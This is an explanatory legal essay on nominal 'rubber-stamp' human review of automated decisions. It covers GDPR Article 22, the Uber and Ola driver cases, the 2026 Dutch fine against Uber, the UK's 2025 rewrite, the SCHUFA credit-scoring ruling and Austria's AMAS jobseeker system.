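# Nominal human review of automated decisions: cases, testimony and proposed reforms

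## How the presence of a human changes what the law requires

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends to make or guide a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applicants, insurers to assess claims, and public agencies to allocate benefits. Many laws governing these systems depend on whether a human took part in the decision. Some apply only when nobody did, while others apply in any case and require someone to take part.

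Both kinds of law leave a gap, known here as the human review loophole. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, can appoint a reviewer who approves whatever the software produces. This nominal review can take a decision outside a law, or satisfy a duty the law imposes, without changing any outcome. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that to avoid the protections of European data law, companies "merely need to institute human review departments". Clyde was making a point about incentives and named no company that had done this.

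Nominal review, also called token review or rubber-stamping, is human involvement that formally exists but has no real influence on the outcome. Meaningful review is involvement by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. A reviewer's agreement with the software does not show which kind of review took place, since the reviewer may have studied the file and found that the software was right. Even a careful review is nominal if the reviewer has no power to change the result.

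### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank gathers her income, account history and credit bureau file, and a statistical model turns these data into a score, say 540. The software recommends refusal because the score is below 600, the cut-off that the bank's managers set months earlier for all applicants. A loan officer sees the recommendation and signs it. The bank then sends her the refusal. This outcome is the first stage that affects her. If she appeals, another employee reviews the case.

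The process can also run without the loan officer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes this shorter chain, in which data produce a score and a cut-off turns the score into an outcome. People are still involved, because somebody wrote the model and somebody chose the cut-off of 600. But if that involvement counted, no decision would ever be fully automated, and a law about automated decisions would have no practical effect, as Bygrave (2000) pointed out in *Minding the machine*. So human involvement generally counts in law only if a person has the individual applicant's case in front of them after the recommendation and before the outcome.

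A deployer can also require human review for only some applicants. When the European Commission drafted its first rules on the subject, it accepted that a bank could approve loans based on the score alone, as long as a person studied the case before the bank refused anyone.

### Three jobs the law gives to a human

**Some laws apply only when no human is involved.** The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Some American bills include narrower rules of this kind. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) found that under these bills, any human review of a healthcare document, for instance, frees a business from disclosing that it used AI, and warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause".

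Where a law works this way, nominal review removes every protection the law attached to automation, including the loan applicant's right to contest the decision. If the duty to tell her about the software depends on the same condition, she may never find out that there was anything to contest.

**The human's presence is a required safeguard.** These laws apply whatever the deployer does and require, among other things, that a person take part. A 2025 Virginia law forbids AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". A Washington law, also in Khan's survey, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to supervise certain AI systems.

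When review is nominal, a law like this stays in force, but the duty it imposes has no substance. The deployer may even be better off than without the duty, because it can show a court a signature. The reviewer may be worse off, because they can be blamed when the system fails. Khan describes workers in this position with the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Some laws assign reviewers tasks that make this more likely. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, observes that the AI Act expects overseers to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and know when to stop a system, which presumes "almost superhuman capacities".

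**A human hears the complaint afterwards.** Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may let software remove a post, but appropriately qualified staff must take part in handling the user's complaint. Similarly, where the GDPR allows software to decide alone under a contract or with the person's consent, that person may demand human intervention.

In this arrangement, the original decision is openly automated and a human reviews it on appeal. If the review is nominal, it repeats the automated decision and uses up the applicant's appeal. Even a sincere review may achieve little. Writing about the GDPR's predecessor, Bygrave noted that a successful objection obliged the deployer only to re-examine its criteria critically, not to change them. Verfassungsblog also expresses doubt that review after the fact can undo the harm an automated removal has already done.

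One statute can give a human more than one of these roles, as the GDPR does. Nominal review can then defeat the law twice, first by keeping a decision outside its scope and, if that fails, by serving as the response to a complaint.

### Why legislators relied on a person

French officials worked through much of this problem before automation was widespread. In 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. After the scandal, the government appointed an expert commission, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), which found few actual abuses and worried mainly about the future. It distrusted the computer's reputation for never being wrong, because people who used its results would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. The commission concluded that computing would be useful if people used it to prepare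 their decisions and really exercised their judgment before deciding.

So the condition that the judgment be real is as old as the idea of requiring a human. The commission also saw how this condition could fail. It noted that when planners used computer models for transport or energy, the official in charge usually could not analyse the model and had only common sense with which to challenge it. Power then passed to the specialists who built the model. A reviewer who lacks the competence and information to disagree is in much the same position.

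*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints two rules from the law that followed in 1978. Public bodies and private companies could not base a decision that assessed someone's behaviour *solely* on an automated profile of that person. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all. Only the rule for courts could not be satisfied by nominal review, because a judge's signature did not make it lawful to use the profile. The rule for public bodies and private companies became the European model.

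The legislators' reasons were less naive than critics of human review sometimes suggest. The parliamentary report on the bill conceded that human decisions were fallible. According to Djeffal, the legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" and had in mind the "crime coefficients" then under discussion in the United States.

When the European Commission took up the idea in 1990, it argued instead that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, and that they lose that chance when an institution looks only at their "data shadow". Two years later it also worried, much as the French had, that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts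 it.

These two reasons do not support the same remedy. Adding a person who listens will help if the problem is that nobody listens to the applicant, but if the problem is that people defer to computers, the added person may defer too. The Commission seems to have noticed this difficulty, because its explanation of the 1992 draft treated a user who strictly applied the system's result as falling under the ban. The text of the law did not include that explanation. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated them, but it did not define "solely".

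In 2000, Bygrave interpreted "solely" as covering any case in which a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A decision formally made by an employee would still count as automated if nobody had actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. On this reading, nominal review gives the deployer no legal advantage.

Not everyone accepts that reading. Djeffal reports that some commentators on the GDPR would disregard a human who lacks competence or actual influence, while others stress that the human remains accountable even when the involvement is a formality. The second view has some merit, because an official who signs a refusal can at least be made to answer for it. But this protects the applicant only if somebody later holds the official to account, and the refusal stands in the meantime.

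Lawmakers had at least two chances to settle the matter in the text of the law. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, recommended confirming that human intervention must be real, not merely formal. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67500*, the deputy Philippe Le Ray asked the government what it intended to do about this recommendation. Two years later, the government replied by describing a new transparency law that would require agencies to publish the rules of their main algorithms and tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision. These requirements may be useful, but they do not test whether the reviewer did anything.

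The European Parliament also voted in 2014 to forbid significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment with an explanation of the result. Djeffal calls this version even stricter than the French law. It was dropped in negotiations with the member states and the Commission, and the GDPR kept "solely".

American legislatures took up the idea later and in larger numbers. Khan describes a surge of state bills since 2025, whose wording ranges from "involvement" and "review" to "meaningful review" and "significant oversight". Some give workers the right to override the software, and others require the reviewer to gather independent evidence. A 2025 Texas law goes further and, according to Khan, prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. This is similar in structure to the rule France adopted for its courts in 1978.

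Verfassungsblog warns that an unexamined "human exceptionalism" in EU law can protect bad practices because people carry them out, and can overlook well-designed automation that would do better. If that is right, the law should test whether a human reviewer reduces errors or provides a fairer hearing, which cannot be established by checking only that a reviewer is present.

### How much machine influence is enough

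The word "solely" is one example of a threshold, the degree of machine influence at which a law begins to apply. The main ones in current use are these, in their ordinary meaning:

| Threshold | The law begins to apply when... |
|---|---|
| Solely | no person has any real influence on the decision |
| Replace or substantially replace | the output stands in for a human decision, entirely or nearly so |
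| Substantially assist or replace | the output takes the place of human judgment or gives it heavy support |
| Primarily rely | the output is the main basis, even if a person considered other things |
| Materially influence | the output made a real difference, whoever took the decision |

The last four terms come from rulemaking in New York City, California and Colorado, and their legal definitions can differ greatly from their ordinary meanings.

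How much a deployer gains from nominal human review depends on the law's threshold. If the law covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a deployer can avoid the law entirely by passing off its reviewer as a real decision-maker. If the output need only "materially influence" the decision, even a conscientious review does not take the decision outside the law, so a deployer gains much less from a sham one. However, this lower threshold also covers deployers whose staff think hard about every case and use the software as one of several aids.

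### No review, decayed review and evasion

From the applicant's side, three quite different situations can look the same.

Sometimes no human reviews the decision. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts when the ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, these decisions were fully automated, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

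Press accounts differ on whether anyone reviewed Uber's automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, wrote that there was "no human review at all". Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) referred to a failure to provide "adequate human review", which could suggest that somebody had reviewed the cases badly. The Board's summary supports Rijo's account. The case is therefore good evidence that large companies have let software decide alone, but it is not evidence about rubber-stamping.

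In other organisations, review starts out as a serious check but deteriorates, even if nobody planned it. The caseload grows, the software is usually right, managers want files closed, and reviewers gradually stop examining the cases. Clyde gives the example of content moderation on social networks, where moderators under pressure to work faster tick boxes that match removal policies.

The third possibility is deliberate evasion, in which a deployer adds a reviewer, or keeps one powerless, to escape a legal duty. Showing this requires evidence of purpose, such as an internal message or an instruction not to depart from the software. A low override rate, meaning that reviewers change few of the system's outputs, is not enough, because accurate software, tired reviewers and a cynical employer can each produce one.

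### What different kinds of testimony are worth

Most of what outsiders know about human review comes from people with a stake in how it is seen, so the circumstances in which they gave their accounts matter.

In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before trial. Because lying is a crime and the opposing lawyer can press for detail, depositions are strong evidence of what the witness did and saw, such as how many files he or she signed in a day and whether the screen showed the underlying records. They are weaker evidence of what colleagues did, and weaker still of why the company designed the process as it did.

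Evidence given to a legislature is held to looser standards. Many witnesses do not speak under oath, committees choose whom to invite, and a witness may face no hostile questions. The evidence is most valuable when an organisation admits something against its own interest.

Public comments on an agency's draft rule are advocacy. Nearly anyone can file one, usually without an oath. They reliably show what companies and campaigners want and what they expect a rule to cost, but they are poor evidence of what happens inside a claims department unless the commenter attaches records.

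Allegations in a lawsuit need the most care, because reports of court rulings easily make them look proven. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge has normally assumed that the plaintiff's untested factual claims are true in order to decide whether the alleged conduct would be illegal.

A finding by a court or regulator carries more weight than any of these, because the deciding body has examined evidence, heard the accused party and given reasons. But it covers only one deployer over one period, and an appeal can overturn it. The Uber decision is such a finding, and Uber has appealed, so no court has given a final ruling on it yet.

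## "Solely automated" decisions in European and British law

European courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as human involvement, because Article 22 of the GDPR depends on it. British courts face the same question. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten that article.

### The conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. In practice it works as a prohibition, so the person does not have to object first. It applies when three conditions hold together:

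- The deployer has taken a decision about someone.
- It based the decision solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability or performance at work.
- The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects them about as seriously.

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists four conditions instead of three by splitting the middle one in two, which makes it clearer that "solely" is a separate test.

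When the bank refuses the loan applicant with the low score, it makes a decision about her, and lawyers commonly give automated credit scoring as an example of something with significant effects. The bank can do little about either fact, but it can choose whether a loan officer looks at the recommendation before she receives her answer, and that choice may decide whether Article 22 applies. *Strengthening legal protection* notes that the article arguably does not cover a bank employee who refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and that such systems "appear to escape the prohibition". Escaping it need not involve bad faith, since many banks had loan officers long before they had scoring software.

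A solely automated decision can still be lawful if the deployer needs it to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must offer safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

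Many countries outside the EU have adopted or proposed similar rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which include a right to human intervention after the decision. But this right helps only people who know about it. Rijo reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had it, according to survey research the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026.

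### The regulators' guidelines on fabricated involvement

Article 22 does not define "solely". The main official interpretation is in WP251, the guidelines on automated decisions that the Article 29 Working Party adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party was the body through which the EU's national data protection authorities worked together before the GDPR.

Under these guidelines, a deployer "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". For example, if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. When the deployer assesses the risks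 of its data processing, it should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

This is close to Bygrave's reading of the older directive, which also depended on real influence. The guidelines add criteria that an outsider can check, such as whether the reviewer's job includes the power to overrule the software. The test does not require a deliberate trick, despite the word "fabricating", so a review that began as a serious check and gradually became routine would also fail it.

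The WP251 guidelines are a good indication of how regulators will enforce the article, and national courts often draw on them. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018 and endorsed the guidelines, has the task of promoting consistent application of the GDPR, but its guidelines do not bind courts. A deployer that disagrees with them can argue for another reading before a judge, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole Union.

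The EU's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a deployer could meet those rules, make its overseers aware of automation bias, and still take a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The argument relies partly on the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

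### Uber's reviewers before two Amsterdam courts

Two Amsterdam courts examined the same review process at Uber and came to opposite conclusions. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to Uber, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and alerted its risk team. Staff then investigated under internal protocols, which required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. Uber closed an account only if two of them agreed.

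On paper this was a careful review, and the district court accepted it in March 2021. WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *March 2021*, says the court found human intervention because two employees took the final decision. A note by the law firm De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, adds that the court based its finding of "meaningful human intervention" on Uber's own explanation.

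The court had a procedural reason to accept Uber's description of its team. In Dutch civil cases, a judge treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the drivers had not contested the description. The ruling therefore established little about how the reviewers worked. Gellert and colleagues nevertheless thought this part of the case clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations complained that drivers now had to show they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency.

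In a separate case that year, an Amsterdam court annulled what it called Uber's "automated decisions" to deactivate drivers and ordered the company to reinstate them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. The court gave a default judgment because Uber did not present a defence. In both 2021 cases the winning side's account went unchallenged, so neither is good evidence of what happened inside the company.

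The Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded more from Uber when it ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but the court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers, quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber also failed to explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary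 block, before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The court held that Uber had made solely automated decisions about those three drivers and had infringed Article 22. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that this overturned the district court's finding on human review. The fourth driver lost. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

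As a court finding, the judgment is some of the strongest evidence on nominal review, but the court found that Uber had failed to prove its case. The accounts of the judgment give no override rate and no record of how long the reviewers spent on each file, and they do not report that Uber created the team to get around the GDPR. Some of the Kraków staff may have read the files closely, but Uber did not bring evidence to show this, which was enough for it to lose under Article 22.

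Evidence of an interview persuaded the court in the fourth driver's case. A deployer can easily prove that it held an interview, but proving that someone thought about a file is much harder unless the deployer keeps records of what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed. An interview does not guarantee a fair result, since the interviewer may already have decided.

#### What the drivers could find out

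The drivers had gone to court partly to learn how Uber's algorithms worked. The court of appeal limited the right to meaningful information about a system's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), arguing that people also have an interest in an explanation when a person makes the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part in it. Austria's data protection authority had allowed a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020.

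Under the narrow reading, a driver needs information from inside the company to show that a review was nominal, but has a right to an explanation only once the review has been found to be nominal. The court of appeal eased this difficulty by expecting Uber to produce the evidence about its own staff. If the court had accepted the company's description, as the district court did, the drivers would have had no practical way to challenge that description.

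In October 2023 the district court held that Uber had still not complied with the order to provide information in the case of two drivers, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, says Uber had supplied only more detail about its human review and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected that argument and added that Uber "may" have been withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. Her remark concerned disclosure, and she did not find that the reviewers were a sham.

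#### The Ola case

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the dispute was mostly about how seriously the software's decisions affected drivers. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. In 2021 the district court found that these penalties fell under Article 22 and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in Europe of a court recognising such a right. But the court was not persuaded that Ola's earnings profiles or the way it allocated trips affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22, and it took a similar view of how Uber matched drivers with passengers.

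In 2023, the court of appeal ruled more favourably for the drivers. It held that Uber's pricing system affected them considerably, because it applied to every trip and each decision had financial consequences. It also ordered Ola to disclose information about its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Even without a human reviewer, a deployer can stay outside Article 22 if a court considers the effect of each automated decision too minor.

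### The 2026 fine concerned decisions nobody reviewed

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for a different failure. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that had received the original complaint, gives the reason as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" when Uber automatically suspended drivers and closed their accounts between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

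Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. In a statement carried by ABC News in *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber added that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago".

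Not all of these replies address the finding. On fraud, the authority objected to temporary blocks, but Uber replied that people reviewed the permanent ones. Permanent blocks were at issue in the Amsterdam court case, where Uber could not show that its reviewers had any real influence. The authority also found that software permanently removed some drivers for low ratings, which Uber says never happened.

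Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year out of five and excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud. Rijo notes that the authority has not published its own count. The number of drivers affected is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether a person took the decisions. The authority set the fine at roughly 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

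The fine therefore concerns a lack of review, whereas the 2023 judgment concerns a review that Uber could not show to be real. The fine still matters to critics of rubber-stamping because it shows that a large company can operate without reviewers for years before a regulator acts. French drivers first complained in 2020, and the penalty came six years later.

Uber's pending appeal could still change the result. Rijo cites a May 2026 analysis which found that companies had overturned or were still contesting close to 40% of announced GDPR fines by value. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. In a separate case published by Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants allege that Uber's software allocates rides with no human involved.

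### The British rewrite

The UK has changed both the definition of a solely automated decision and its legal consequences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

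The Act's definition puts into statute what the EU leaves to guidelines. A British deployer can no longer argue that, because the law says only "solely", a signature is enough. But the Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful, and its definition does not include WP251's criteria of authority and competence. Article 22D instead lets the Secretary of State make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out token approval or to declare a fairly light check sufficient.

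The bigger change is that the Act permits solely automated decisions by default, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. It keeps the prohibition only for decisions based entirely or partly on special categories of personal data, such as health data. Deployers may therefore act on most predictions about consumer credit or the risk of reoffending without human involvement. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, they must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

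A British bank can now use software alone to refuse the loan applicant, without relying on a contract, her consent or a law that authorises it. It has less reason than before to appoint a loan officer who merely signs, but it still has some, because meaningful human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22C. *Unequal Uncertainty* adds that the right to meaningful information about the system's logic now applies only to decisions within that article. A bank that passed off a nominal reviewer as a real one would therefore avoid both the duties in Article 22C and the duty to provide that information.

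Another weakness in the safeguards is that Article 22C requires "human intervention" without repeating the word "meaningful". A deployer might therefore argue that a quick second look satisfies the duty, even though the same look would not have counted as involvement in the original decision. Courts may well reject that argument, since a right to contest a decision is worth little if nobody seriously reconsiders it.

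The drivers' organisations had criticised this approach while Parliament was considering an earlier bill, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. On the day it won in Amsterdam, Worker Info Exchange warned that the bill would "strip workers of protections" like those the drivers had just used. ADCU made the same complaint that October. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but the 2025 Act takes the same approach.

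These statements are advocacy from the winning side in a lawsuit, and they are only partly right about the law that followed. A driver in the same position as the three who won could still argue under Article 22A that the reviewers were nominal, and the wording probably makes that argument easier. But winning it would bring less, because the law no longer prohibits such a decision unless it involves special-category data. The driver could demand an explanation and a human reconsideration.

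### The Commission's proposed rewording

The European Commission proposed a more limited change in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025. As Rijo describes it, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which a deployer may decide by automated means alone. It would also state explicitly that a deployer may do so even if a human could have taken the decision.

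That last point matters most for the contract exception. At present a deployer must show that it needs the automated decision for the contract. WP251 interprets this narrowly, treating the automated method as unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive one exists. A bank that employs loan officers would have difficulty meeting this test. Under the proposed wording, employing them would no longer count against it.

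Companies that can rely on a contract would then have less need for a nominal reviewer, much as in Britain. The applicant would not necessarily gain, because although she would be spared a pretence of review, the bank would also have less reason to give her a real one before refusing her. The dispute over what "solely" means would continue for decisions outside the exceptions.

Rijo suggests that the Uber case would have been different if this text had been law between 2018 and 2022. Uber could at least have argued that its contracts with drivers required automatic blocks, whether or not staff were available to check them. The finding that Uber failed to inform drivers rests on a separate article of the GDPR.

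The proposal was not yet law when the Dutch authority announced the fine in August 2026, and it cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The Dutch authority has continued to prepare guidance. It opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and another, on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in April 2026.

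## Decisions settled before a human looks

The Uber litigation was about what staff did with the files that reached them. In many other processes, which files reach a person matters more. Even a careful reviewer with full authority can influence very little, because an earlier score or filter has already decided most of the results.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for five jobs. A screening tool scores them and rejects the lowest 900. A recruiter reads the remaining 100 and hires five people. The employer can truthfully say that a human makes its hiring decisions, even though no one read 900 of the 995 rejected applications.

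The recruiter may be excellent at her job and often disagree with the tool about the 100 files she reviews. Her override rate will then suggest that her review is effective, but it excludes the 900 files she never opened. Giving her more time or authority would not help those applicants, because they are eliminated before her work begins.

If the tool sends the rejections, there is a good case that each of the 900 is a separate decision under Article 22, whatever happens to the other 100 applicants. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. Even a simple filter can count. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which Finland's data protection ombudsman applied the article to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants based on age alone.

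The case is harder if the software only ranks the 1,000 applications and rejects nobody. Suppose the recruiter works down the list and stops at about the hundredth file, having found five people she likes. The other 900 applicants are no better off than if the software had rejected them, but the employer can say that the tool merely sorted the files and that the recruiter was free to read on. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance vendor's blog post, makes a similar point about tools that hide low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view.

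The employer argues that a human made the decision and the ranking was only preparation for it. A German credit agency made much the same argument before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

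The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, so it met the "solely" condition. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

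The ruling moved the decision earlier in the process. When the score counts as the decision, a court no longer has to ask whether the bank's loan officer was a real or nominal reviewer. Her conduct matters only as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on the score. For decisions that begin with a score, the threshold is now closer to "primarily rely" than to the ordinary meaning of "solely".

Mike goes further and reads the ruling as confirming that any human in the process must genuinely evaluate the software's output. This seems to overstate the ruling, since the Court set no test for reviewers and only repeated that the safeguards for permitted automated decisions must include a right to human intervention.

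The Court's main worry was a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision and so would have no duty to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have that duty, but it generally could not fulfil it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The Court said that reading Article 22 this narrowly would create a "risk of circumventing" it, but did not find that SCHUFA and the banks had divided up the work in order to escape the law.

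As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Germany has a statute on the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute met the conditions for an exception, and the CJEU left the question to that court. The CJEU strengthened the applicant's position again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Mike, the CJEU held that an agency must explain its scoring intelligibly, and that a court or regulator must weigh any trade secrecy claim against the person's rights.

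#### How strong is "strongly"?

The ruling applies when the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU took this phrase from the Wiesbaden court's question and did not define it. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved. So a bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but it is unclear from the judgment whether a bank that refuses 70% of them is too. The German version adds to the uncertainty because it uses *maßgeblich*, which is arguably closer to "decisively" than to "strongly".

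The CJEU also did not have to decide whether lenders relied on the score or independently agreed with it, because the referring court's question already included the finding that they relied on it.

It was also unclear whether the ruling covered a deployer that calculates its own scores. The gap the Court described arises because one company holds the information and another makes the final decision. A bank with an in-house model has the information it needs to explain its scores, so the Court's reasoning arguably does not apply to it. Two weeks after the ruling, an Austrian court nevertheless applied that reasoning to a case in which a public agency filled both roles.

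### Jobseeker scoring in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed software called AMAS to assess jobseekers. AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a set number of days within a set period, using details such as their age group, gender, education, health impairments and caring duties. It then placed them in a group with high, medium or low chances. An adviser was supposed to discuss this result with the jobseeker before settling the classification.

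According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people classified in the lowest group still had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021, when it was due to become mandatory for advisers, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but said that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them. It also feared that advisers with shortened appointments would routinely adopt the calculated value. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December, reasoning that advisers made the final decision.

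Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the SCHUFA ruling before deciding the authority's appeal. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), it overturned the lower court's judgment. It pointed out that the lender in the SCHUFA case had also made the final decision, so the advisers' final say could not settle the matter. The guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on AMAS, but AMAS could still have been decisive. The court sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else advisers considered and to what extent.

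On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found the advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them and were instructed to consider factors that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. They could correct the calculated value, and the software could not overwrite the correction. The AMS also tracked these corrections so it could step in if an adviser accepted every result.

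A court made this finding after a second look at the evidence. The process it describes is much better than the one in the hiring example, because every jobseeker met a person. But most of the evidence in PPC Land's account concerns how the AMS designed the process. The data protection authority had cited expert reports on automation bias, and the court answered that the AMS had given clear instructions and set up controls. PPC Land gives no figure for how often advisers changed a classification during the pilot, which began in late 2018.

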